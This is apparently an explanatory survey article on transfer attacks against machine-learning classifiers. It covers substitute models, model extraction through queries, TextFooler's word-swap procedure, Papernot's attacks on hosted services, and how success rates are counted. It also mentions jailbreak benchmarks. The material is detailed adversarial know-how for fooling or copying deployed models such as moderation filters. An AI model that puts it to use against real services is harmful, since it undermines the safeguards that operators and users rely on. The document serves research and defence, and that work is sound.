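# Transfer attacks on text models: substitute models and the data used to train them

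## What a transfer attack on a text model is

A transfer attack is a way to make a machine-learning model (the victim) give wrong answers when the attacker cannot look inside it. The attacker finds inputs that cause errors in a second model that does the same job (the substitute), then sends those inputs to the victim. When the attack works, it is because models trained for the same task tend to share some of their mistakes. Some authors call the victim the "target" and the substitute the "surrogate", "imitation model" or "extracted model".

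Much of the work on text concerns classifiers. A text classifier assigns a passage one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or sports news or business news. Companies use classifiers to moderate content and also sell access to them. People had reasons to fool classifiers well before neural networks became common. *TCAB* (2022), a large benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, traces such attacks back nearly twenty years, to spammers evading spam filters.

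Transfer attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed so that a model errs although a human reader would still give the original answer. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a widely used software library for such attacks, gives an example in which one word is changed. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that developers adapt to particular tasks, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99 percent confidence. With "Spotless" in place of "Perfect", it labelled the sentence negative with 100 percent confidence. An attacker can change the pixels of an image so slightly that nobody notices, but two different sentences always look different, so an attack on text has to settle for a change that keeps the meaning and reads naturally.

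### What the attacker can see

An attacker's method depends on their access to the model. In the white-box case, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. In the black-box case, the attacker can only send inputs and read answers. An input and its answer make up a query. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places a range of grey-box cases between these two in its taxonomy of attacks. For instance, an attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or may have data distributed like the training set.

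Black-box models also differ in how much detail they return. A soft label is the full set of class probabilities, such as 0.94 negative and 0.06 positive. A hard label is only the predicted class, here "negative". With soft labels, an attacker can see that a small change to the text has lowered the negative probability from 0.94 to 0.90, and can make more changes in the same direction. With hard labels, the attacker sees no effect until the predicted class changes. NIST calls attacks that use soft labels score-based and attacks that use hard labels decision-based.

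### One word-substitution attack, step by step

The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, which *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) introduced for the black-box, soft-label setting. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier correctly labelled this film review negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." After the attack changed it to "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality", the classifier labelled it positive. The procedure below comes from the paper, but the probabilities and the order of the swaps are invented for illustration.

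Suppose the classifier gives the original review 0.94 for negative. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far that probability falls:

$$I_i = F_{\text{neg}}(X) - F_{\text{neg}}(X \text{ without word } i)$$

Without "contrived" the probability is 0.71, a drop of 0.23. Without "totally" it is 0.82, and without "situations" it is 0.86. Deleting "characters" barely changes it. If a deletion flips the label, the formula adds the gain in the new label's probability, so that word ranks higher. The algorithm sorts the words by these drops and removes function words such as "the", because swapping them would break the grammar.

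It then turns to "contrived" and collects up to 50 near-synonyms from a table of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. It keeps only those with the same part of speech, and drops any that would change the sentence too much, as measured by a separate model that scores sentence similarity. It tries each remaining candidate in the sentence and queries the classifier. Suppose "engineered" lowers the probability of negative to 0.78, the lowest of any candidate. The label is still negative, so TextFooler keeps "engineered" and moves on to the next word. Replacing "totally" with "fully" lowers the probability to 0.61, and replacing "situations" with "circumstances" lowers it to 0.44. The label is now positive, so the attack stops. If several candidates for the same word had flipped the label, TextFooler would have chosen the one that left the sentence closest to the original.

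Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0 to 11.5 percent. Much of that drop came from ranking the words by importance. When they changed the same number of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 percent. Deleting a word is a crude way to measure its importance, though. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEP-Attack* that deleting a word alters the context of every other word and so distorts the scores.

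The attack also needs many queries. For this twelve-word review, it makes thirteen before trying the first synonym, one for the original and one for each deletion. On average, TextFooler made 166 queries per short review against BERT, and 1,134 per review on the IMDB film site, where reviews average 215 words. A commercial service can charge for each query, cap the number, or notice a stream of near-identical sentences from one customer.

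### Moving the search to a substitute

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs the same search on their own model, which they can query without limit and whose gradients they can compute. The attacker trains or downloads this substitute, then runs an attack such as TextFooler against it until it makes a mistake. The attacker then sends the resulting text to the victim, which takes one query. Papernot and colleagues described this sequence for machine learning in general in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), using substitutes that they trained on the victim's own answers.

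Papers differ on whether an attack that relied on such earlier queries counts as a transfer attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image models, defines the transfer setting as one where the attacker sends the target no queries while generating the examples. Liu and colleagues go further and describe an attacker with no access to any information about the target. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) queried the target thousands of times to train their substitute before attacking it. Training a copy from a model's answers is called model extraction. The attacker pays for these queries only once, however many texts they later alter, and the cost can be small. He and colleagues estimated the cost of one extraction with 7,098 queries at $7.10, based on Google's prices.

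A substitute can learn from several kinds of material:

- The victim's own training set, if it is public or has leaked. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) lists this as an option even for an attacker who cannot query the victim at all.
- Similar public data, meaning labelled text for the same task from another source. *Explain2Attack* (2020) trained its substitute on a different dataset from the victim's, and used it to decide which words to attack.
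- The victim's answers to queries, which serve as the labels.
- Generated text, which the attacker produces by rule or with a language model.
- Unlabelled text, which is easy to collect but leaves the attacker to find labels somewhere.

The entries overlap because training data has two parts, the texts and the labels, and an attacker can get them from different places. In one experiment, He and colleagues sent the victim its own training texts without the labels. In another, they sent Amazon reviews or news articles that the victim had never been trained on. The labels came from the victim in both cases. Knowing that an attacker used queries is therefore not enough to tell how close the queried texts were to the victim's own data, which matters a good deal in practice.

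Transfer attacks are also much weaker than direct attacks unless the attacker takes steps to improve them. Jin and colleagues gave BERT the IMDB reviews that had fooled a small convolutional network, and BERT still classified 90.2 percent of them correctly. When TextFooler attacked BERT directly on the same dataset, BERT's accuracy fell to 13.6 percent.

### Counting successes

Three measures recur in this literature, and papers do not always specify which one they report. In an invented example, an attacker starts with 1,000 labelled texts, of which the victim classifies 900 correctly. The attacker uses a substitute to alter those 900 texts, and 700 of the altered texts fool the substitute. The attacker sends these 700 to the victim, and 280 fool it as well.

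The transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the substitute that also fool the victim, here 280 out of 700, or 40 percent. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) call this the fooling rate in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*. The attack success rate is the share of the victim's originally correct classifications that the attack turns into errors, here 280 out of 900, or 31 percent. Some papers instead report accuracy after the attack, here 620 out of 1,000, or 62 percent.

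| Measure | Count (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute fooled | 700 of 900 | 78% |
| Transfer rate | 280 of 700 | 40% |
| Attack success rate | 280 of 900 | 31% |
| Victim's accuracy after the attack | 620 of 1,000 | 62% |

The attack success rate is the product of the first two rows, 78 percent times 40 percent, so it can rise without any improvement in transfer. If an attacker permits more word swaps per text, and so fools the substitute on 855 of the 900 texts instead of 700, the same 40 percent transfer rate gives 342 successes, and the attack success rate rises to 38 percent. If a paper reports only the transfer rate, readers can't tell how often the attack fools the substitute, which may be rarely.

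The success rate also depends on which texts are counted. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a real run against a film-review classifier. The software skipped 43 of 200 reviews because the model had already misclassified them. It attacked the other 157 and succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5 percent. Skipping the 43 is the right choice, since the model got them wrong without any attack. Many transfer results use a looser count, the share of altered texts that the victim gets wrong, including those whose originals it also got wrong. In the invented example, suppose the attacker had also altered the 100 texts the victim misclassified from the start, fooled the substitute on 75 of them, and the victim stayed wrong on all 75. The looser count gives 355 out of 775, or 46 percent, although the attack caused no additional errors in the victim.

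Agreement measures how often the substitute gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines it as the fraction of inputs on which the two models' top labels coincide. Agreement differs from accuracy. Two classifiers that are each 90 percent accurate on a two-way task could agree on every text if they fail on the same ones, or on only 80 percent if they never fail on the same text. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that, in model extraction, a faithful copy of an imperfect victim has to copy its errors as well. A transfer attack relies on such shared errors. But researchers usually measure agreement on ordinary text, and two models can agree on nearly all ordinary reviews while reacting quite differently to text engineered to fool them.

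### What repeated tries do

All of this assumes one altered text per original. Some attackers send several versions and count a success if any of them works. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 10 percent, ten tries raise the success rate to $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent, without any improvement in the attack itself.

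Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the two kinds of figure in a published comparison of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a chat model to comply with a harmful request. The new method scored 89 percent and the older one 31 percent, but the new method drew 392 responses per request and kept the most promising, while the older one drew a single response. In 392 tries, a request that works one time in a hundred has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the comparison cannot show which method is better.

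The formula can also overstate the gain from repeated tries. An average success rate of 10 percent might mean that the attack has a one-in-ten chance on every text, or that it always works on a tenth of the texts and never on the rest. In the second case, ten tries still give 10 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a version of this when they repeated the experiment. Over most settings for how randomly the model picks its words, the single-try success rate stayed around 20 percent, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more requests moved from almost no chance to a small one. Ten variants of one review, all built on the same substitute, are also unlikely to be independent, so the gain from ten tries in a transfer attack will probably be smaller than the formula gives.

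Counting the best of several tries is legitimate if the paper says so, since a real attacker may well have several tries. Liu and colleagues define an attack as successful if any of $K$ candidate texts fools the victim. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of a language model against a persistent automated attacker, and it reports the share of attempts that worked separately from the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked. In areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, single attempts rarely worked, but at least one attempt worked in most scenarios. Each number alone would therefore give a very different impression of how safe the model was.

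### The true label has to stay the same

These counts are meaningful only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, require that an ideal classifier give the altered text the same label as the original. If a swap turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, a classifier that labels it negative is correct. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe a case where TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, but a human reader might also judge the altered text negative.

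A change that keeps a text's meaning usually keeps its correct label too, but not always. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. Depending on the use, Morris and colleagues also require that the text stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and not look tampered with. For example, a forger trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while the readers of an illegally copied book may not care that someone has altered it.

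Attack software approximates the condition with thresholds on word and sentence similarity, so the success rate depends on where those thresholds are set. When Jin and colleagues switched off their sentence-similarity check, BERT's accuracy on film reviews after the attack fell from 11.5 to 6.2 percent. In the invented example, if human readers would relabel 70 of the 280 texts that fooled the victim, the attack success rate is 210 out of 900, or 23 percent instead of 31.

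## 2016–2017: A substitute trained on synthetic queries

In attacks on neural networks published before 2016, the attacker either knew the victim's weights and could compute its gradients, or had a large labelled dataset for the same task and could train a substitute on it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had shown in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the second option could work, because an image altered to fool one network often fools another.

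Their main test used MNIST, a public set of 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They split the 60,000 training images in half, trained two networks on one half and a third on the other, and computed the smallest changes to the test images that would fool each network. Images altered to fool a network trained on one half were misclassified 5 to 8 percent of the time by networks trained on the other half, against about 2 percent for unaltered images. Enlarging the changes raised this to between 22 and 50 percent. The two networks trained on the same half misclassified 96 and 98 percent of each other's images with enlarged changes, so sharing training data made a large difference.

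An attacker without the victim's training data would therefore need tens of thousands of labelled images and would still do worse. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) removed the need for a large dataset by having the victim supply the labels. The attacker can send the victim images and read the hard label for each, and starts with about a hundred examples. The rest of the training data is synthetic, made from those examples by a rule that brightens or darkens each pixel by a small fixed amount. All the experiments were on images, and researchers who later tried the method on words had to find another rule.

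### The algorithm

The attacker first chooses an architecture for the substitute $F$. This takes only a rough idea of the task, such as knowing that convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, suit pictures. The attacker also collects a small seed set $S_0$, such as ten images of each digit. Training then runs in rounds $\rho = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$

1. Send each new image $x$ in the current set $S_\rho$ to the victim, and record the class it returns, $O(x)$.
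2. Train $F$ from scratch on all the images and labels collected so far.
3. Make one new image from each image in the set, and add the new images to it:

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(J_F[O(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

4. Go back to step 1 with the larger set, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Step 3 is Jacobian-based augmentation. $J_F$ is the substitute's Jacobian matrix, with a row for each class and a column for each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the score for that class rises as that pixel gets brighter. $J_F[O(x)]$ is the row for the class that the victim assigned to $x$, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. The step size $\lambda$ was 0.1 in most of the experiments, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The braces contain one new image for each $x$ in the set, and $\cup\, S_\rho$ keeps the old images, so the set doubles each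 round.

Suppose the victim labels a three-pixel image, (0.20, 0.70, 0.95), as class 3, and the substitute's row for class 3 at this image is (0.8, −0.1, 0.3). The signs are (+1, −1, +1), so a step of 0.1 gives (0.30, 0.60, 1.05), and the attacker cuts the last pixel back to 1, the maximum value. Because only the signs matter, the second pixel moves as far as the first, although the score depends on it much less. The attacker then asks the victim to label the new image.

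The method aims to query the victim where the substitute's output changes fastest, since a few labels there reveal more about the victim than labels elsewhere. Papernot and colleagues stress that they designed the method to make the substitute's class boundaries match the victim's, not to make the substitute accurate.

After the last round, the attacker alters real images with the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

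$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x c(F, x, y))$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to each pixel, and $c$ is the substitute's training loss, which is high when $F$ gets the answer wrong. The formula resembles the augmentation step, but it changes an image to raise the substitute's error, whereas augmentation changes a training image to raise the substitute's score for the victim's label.

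### Why random queries failed

An attacker cannot query every possible image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 brightness levels, so the number of possible images is nearly 1,900 digits long. Papernot and colleagues tried querying with random images of Gaussian noise, but the substitutes failed to learn. They think this was because noise does not resemble the images the victim was built for.

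An earlier experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows how little an attacker can learn from a network's labels on noise. They fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to a network trained on MNIST. The network gave some digit a probability above one half on 98 percent of the images, and its average confidence on those images was 93 percent. About 45 percent of the answers were 5s and none were 8s, so an attacker who queried the network with this noise would get no examples labeled 8.

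Random noise is more useful when it is added to real images. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) added noise of varying strength to the images they wanted to alter, then trained substitutes on the victim's responses to the noisy images. Adversarial examples from these substitutes fooled several image models with defences against such attacks. However, their attacker had more information than a hard label, because the victim returned a raw score for every class.

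### Counting the queries

The attacker makes one query per image, and each round doubles the number of images, so starting from $n$ seeds requires $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. With 100 seeds, six rounds require 6,400 queries, about an eighth of the number of labelled images used to train the victim (50,000). Ten rounds would require 102,400.

To slow the growth, the researchers doubled the set only for the first $\sigma$ rounds. In each later round they picked $\kappa$ images from it and augmented only those. They picked them by reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items from a list of unknown length so that every item has the same chance. The procedure fills $\kappa$ places with the first $\kappa$ items, then goes down the list, letting each later item take over a random place with a probability that shrinks as the list goes on. The total cost falls to

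$$n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

With 100 seeds, $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, six rounds cost $100 \cdot 8 + 400 \cdot 3 = 2{,}000$ queries.

| Round | Queries so far, doubling every round | Queries so far, with reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,600 |

A companion paper by three of the same researchers, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how using fewer queries affected the substitute's agreement with the victim, here a neural network. After nine rounds, the substitute trained by plain doubling agreed with the victim on 78 percent of test images. A second refinement, flipping the sign of $\lambda$ every three rounds, raised this to 89 percent. The researchers' explanation is that repeated steps in one direction push pixels past black or white, where clipping distorts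 the image. A negative step lowers the score for the victim's label, moving the image towards a class boundary, which may also have helped. Combining the sign flips with reservoir sampling gave 83 percent agreement, still better than plain doubling, with a small fraction of the queries.

Later estimates of how many queries the method needs are higher. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022), which Papernot co-authored, gives a range of 10,000 to 80,000 on MNIST. It classes the attacker as having a limited amount of data from the victim's own distribution, which is fair, since the seeds are real digits. It estimates that an attack using only synthetic images unlike the real ones needs about 2 million queries on the same task, as well as the victim's scores.

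### The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

The first target was a neural network hosted by MetaMind, which trained models on data that customers uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training images, and 36 hours later the service returned a classifier with 94.97 percent accuracy. Although they were attacking a model made for their own account, the test was realistic in that MetaMind's software had chosen the architecture and training method, and the researchers could see neither.

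The researchers ran the attack with two seed sets. One held 150 images from the MNIST test set, which the victim had not trained on, and the other held 100 digits they wrote themselves on a laptop trackpad. Each substitute went through six rounds of augmentation, and they then altered the 10,000 MNIST test images with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

| Seed set | Substitute's accuracy on the seeds alone | Substitute's accuracy after six rounds | Altered images the victim misclassified |
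|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images | 24.86% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 trackpad digits | 18.70% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The trackpad result is the better evidence that the attacker needs nothing from the victim's data source. That substitute was 14 points less accurate than the other, but its adversarial examples succeeded only 5.5 points less often. It also had fewer seeds, so the source of the seeds may not explain the whole gap.

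Papernot and colleagues call the last column transferability, but it differs from the transfer rate because it counts errors on all the altered images, including those whose originals the victim already misclassified. Correcting for this makes little difference here. If the victim was wrong on about 5 percent of the originals and stayed wrong on all of them, the attack still caused errors on about 83 percent of the rest.

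The size of the change matters more. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, each pixel can shift by almost a third of the range from black to white. People can still read the digits, which were originally nearly pure black and white, but the changes are visible. As $\varepsilon$ grew, the victim's answers also became concentrated in two classes, 4 and 8. At 0.25, it labelled 89 percent of the altered 3s as 8s.

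The second test used colour photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and a victim that the researchers trained themselves on 35,000 images. When the substitute was trained from 500 or 1,000 seeds over six rounds, the victim misclassified between 64.24 and 69.03 percent of the altered images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. By the doubling formula, 1,000 seeds grow to 64,000 queries, which is more than the number of images used to train the victim. In this case the attacker avoided the work of collecting and labelling images, but did not use less data.

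For the last test, the researchers uploaded MNIST to the machine-learning services of Amazon and Google, which produced classifiers with about 92 percent accuracy. Starting from 100 MNIST test images, they trained two substitutes for each victim, a neural network and a logistic regression. Logistic regression is a much simpler model that scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixels. The table gives the share of 10,000 altered images that each victim misclassified, again at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

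| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The figures in the abstract, 96.19 percent for Amazon and 88.94 percent for Google, come from the logistic substitute after 800 queries. The researchers later read in Amazon's documentation that its model was also a logistic regression, so the substitute happened to be the same kind of model as the victim. They never learned what kind Google used. Both services were also easier targets because the seeds came from the same collection of digits as the victims' training data.

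### What more data and better substitutes added

Papernot and colleagues varied one setting at a time against an MNIST victim they had trained themselves. Training the substitute longer, with more rounds of augmentation and so more queries, raised transfer by only 3 to 9 points when $\varepsilon$, the size of the change to each image, was 0.3 or less. At 0.4 and above, it lowered transfer by less than a point. Increasing $\varepsilon$ had a far larger effect. In one series, the victim misclassified 22.35 percent of altered images at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 85.22 percent at 0.5.

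The Amazon and Google results only partly fit this. Going from 800 to 6,400 queries raised the neural substitutes' success by 9 points against Amazon and 13 against Google, but the logistic substitutes gained only 0.2 and 3 points. A simple model has less to learn and seems to have learned most of it from the first 800 labels.

The researchers also concluded that a substitute's accuracy does not correlate strongly with transfer. On traffic signs, examples from the substitute trained from 500 seeds transferred as well as or better than those from the two trained from 1,000, although its accuracy was 60 percent, against 71 percent for the other two. Raising the step size $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 changed the substitute's accuracy by no more than 3 points, but cut transfer at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ from 22.35 to 10.82 percent.

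In their comparison of nine architectures, accuracy and transfer did have a correlation of about 0.88, but this probably reflects how closely each substitute's design resembled the victim's. All nine substitutes started from the same 150 seeds and went through six rounds, and transfer at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ ranged from 43 to 76 percent. The three least accurate substitutes were the ones with no convolutional layers, and the most accurate had exactly the victim's architecture. The other five were between 75 and 79 percent accurate and transferred at 61 to 66 percent, with no clear relation between accuracy and transfer.

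Papernot and colleagues call the effect of architecture limited because, as $\varepsilon$ grows, all the substitutes except the exact copy level off at 72 to 80 percent. But with smaller changes the spread is 33 points, which is hard to call limited. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a related problem with newer image attacks. Under permissive test conditions, the choice of substitute alone can produce high success rates that overstate how well an attack transfers in general.

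### Transfer between kinds of classifier

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim model may well choose a different kind of model as the substitute. *Transferability in Machine Learning* tested how much this matters on MNIST with five kinds of classifier: neural networks; logistic regression; support vector machines, which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the training examples; decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels; and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image.

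In the first experiment, the researchers trained five models of each kind on five separate sets of 10,000 images. Logistic regressions misclassified more than 94 percent of the examples built to fool one another, and neural networks misclassified at least 49 percent. The other three kinds were less vulnerable to examples built to fool models of the same kind.

They then built examples on one kind of classifier and tested them on the others. The support vector machine misclassified 91 percent of the examples built on a logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87 percent. The decision tree was the most vulnerable overall, misclassifying between 47 and 89 percent of altered images depending on which classifier they were built on. The neural network was the least vulnerable, at between 0.8 and 38 percent. A sixth target, which took a majority vote of the five classifiers, misclassified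 up to 44 percent. Not all of these figures are comparable, because the method for attacking decision trees makes much smaller changes than the others. Even so, the neural network's results show that a badly chosen substitute can be nearly useless.

Some substitutes also copy a victim's labels better than others. Neural substitutes trained with both refinements agreed with most kinds of victim on 77 to 83 percent of test images, but with the decision tree on only 49 percent. Support vector machine substitutes matched another support vector machine on 80 percent of images, but a neural network or logistic regression on only 12 percent, little better than guessing among ten digits. The decision tree was the hardest victim to copy and the easiest to fool, which suggests that agreement on ordinary images is a poor guide to vulnerability, although the two results come from separate experiments.

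### Why the examples transfer

Papernot and colleagues explain transfer by the correlation between the substitute's gradients and the victim's. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. If the substitute and victim had the same signs at every pixel, the attacker would make the same change to the image as someone with full access to the victim. If the signs were unrelated, the change would be no more effective against the victim than random noise.

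To test this, they computed the signs in both models for MNIST images, which they could do because they had trained this victim themselves. For each pixel, let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of images on which the sign is positive in the substitute and in the victim, and $r$ the share on which it is positive in both. If the two models were independent, $r$ would equal $pq$. With $N$ images, a chi-square score adds up the departures over all pixels:

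$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \frac{(rN - pqN)^2}{pqN}$$

The nine substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, while random signs scored 596. That rules out independence, but the score does not rank the substitutes by how well they transfer. The substitute with the lowest score, a copy of the victim's architecture, transferred best, and the one with the highest score transferred at 61 percent. A count of matching signs was more informative. Signs matched most often in the middle of the image, where the digits are, and matches became more common over the training rounds. Substitutes that transferred less had fewer pixels where the signs usually matched. This is only a correlation, and the researchers left a formal treatment to later work.

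Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, supplied one. Write $\nabla\ell$ for the gradient of the victim's loss, a measure of its error, and $\nabla\hat\ell$ for the substitute's. For a small change $\delta$ to the input, the victim's loss rises by about $\delta \cdot \nabla\ell$. The attacker does not know $\nabla\ell$, so they move a distance $\varepsilon$ along the substitute's gradient instead, and the victim's loss rises by

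$$\Delta\ell = \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla\hat\ell \cdot \nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|} = \varepsilon\, \|\nabla\ell\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the victim's weights has $\cos\theta = 1$. If that attacker could raise the loss by 2.0, one whose substitute has a cosine of 0.4 would raise it by 0.8.

The success of a transfer attack depends on how steep the victim's loss is and how well the substitute's gradient lines up with the victim's. The attacker can change only the second. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the stability of the substitute's loss. If that loss would look quite different after training on another sample of the same data, the attack may exploit a quirk that the victim does not share. Simpler substitutes tend to be more stable, and attacks built on them often transfer better. They confirmed the pattern on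 handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. In the digit experiments, the victim and substitute trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker sent no queries.

This theory helps explain why accuracy and transfer are only weakly linked. Accuracy depends on the labels a substitute gives to ordinary images, whereas $\cos\theta$ depends on how its scores change around those images, so a substitute can be accurate and still have a low $\cos\theta$. The theory also fits the finding that logistic substitutes did well after 800 queries. However, the derivation assumes that the loss is linear over the whole change, which can fail when every pixel shifts by 0.3.

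Later papers studied transfer between image models. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) traces part of the misalignment to small fluctuations in the substitute's loss. Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of an image smooths them out, and the resulting adversarial examples transfer better. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) proves a lower bound on transfer in terms of gradient similarity and smoothness. It also reports that substitutes trained to resist small changes transfer better than ordinary ones, but those trained to resist large changes lose this advantage, so robustness alone does not seem to determine transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by how well they withstood direct attack, and found no consistent relation between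 a model's rank and how well examples built on it transferred.

### Shared boundaries, and a case where transfer fails

In an older explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave much like linear models, in which many tiny changes add up. If a model has 784 inputs with an average weight of 0.1, moving each input by 0.25 in the worst direction shifts the output by $784 \times 0.1 \times 0.25 = 19.6$. They proposed that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so fail in the same directions. They tested this by building adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time. The idea may not extend to harder tasks. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, cites work that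 found no similarity between the weights of different models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, directly measured the distance between models' boundaries. On MNIST, an image had to move an average of 1.64 units in the adversarial direction to cross the substitute's boundary, and the victim's boundary was only 0.32 units from the substitute's. An attack that moves the image 5 units crosses both boundaries. Training the victim on adversarial examples as a defence widened the gap to 0.63 units, still far too little to stop the attack.

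Because of the same closeness, attacking a substitute can work better than attacking the victim directly. Papernot and colleagues trained a victim to resist changes of 0.15 per pixel, then attacked it with changes of 0.3. Examples built on the victim fooled it 10 percent of the time, while examples built on a substitute fooled it 39 percent of the time. They attribute this to the defence flattening the victim's gradients near the training images, which left a direct attack without a useful direction. The defence had hardly moved the boundary, and the substitute's gradients still pointed to it. When they trained the victim on changes of 0.3 instead, the substitute's examples succeeded only 1.3 percent of the time at that size, and 10 percent at 0.4.

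Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions of attack two models share. For a pair of simple networks on MNIST, they found about 44 directions per image that fooled the substitute, of which about 25 also fooled the victim. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites the 25 figure as evidence that models share large regions of adversarial examples. For a pair of convolutional networks, however, Tramèr and colleagues used the same method and found 15 directions, of which only about 2 transferred.

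Adversarial examples do not always transfer between two accurate but vulnerable models. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by modifying MNIST, giving two central pixels values of the same sign in every 7 and of opposite signs in every 3. A linear model cannot use this clue because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model, which can multiply pixels together, relied on it. The usual gradient method easily fooled the linear model, and flipping the signs of the two pixels easily fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. On the original images, more than 60 percent of adversarial examples had transferred between the two. They left open whether any natural dataset behaves like the modified one.

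They also tested Android malware detection, a task without pixels. They described apps by 1,000 yes-or-no features and trained classifiers that detected malware with over 94 percent accuracy. They then flipped features in the direction that separates the average malicious app from the average harmless one, without using any model's gradients. Flipping fewer than ten features per app cut a linear model's accuracy to 65 percent and a neural network's to 72 percent. Transfer can therefore occur when inputs are discrete, as text is. But an attacker can flip one feature without changing the others, whereas a new word has to fit the sentence around it.

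## 2016–2019: Why the method had to change for text

The substitute attack on images uses gradients twice, once in Jacobian-based augmentation and again to alter the final inputs. Both steps add a small amount to every number in the input. This works because an image is a list of numbers, and changing them gives another image. A text model also computes with numbers, but the attacker has to send it words, and most changes to the numbers do not correspond to any words.

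### A shifted word vector is rarely a word

A neural text classifier first looks up each word in a table of word vectors, or embeddings. Each vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents one word, and words with similar uses usually have similar vectors. An attacker with a substitute model can compute gradients for these numbers and calculate $x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(J)$ for a word as easily as for a pixel. But the resulting vector almost never matches one in the table.

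In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a film-review classifier with a dictionary of 10,000 words, each represented by 128 numbers. A sign step moves every number up or down by $\lambda$, so from any one word it can lead to $2^{128}$ different points, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. At most 10,000 points in the whole space are words. An attacker can clip an out-of-range pixel with little loss, but correcting a word vector is harder because the closest real word may be far away and in a different direction.

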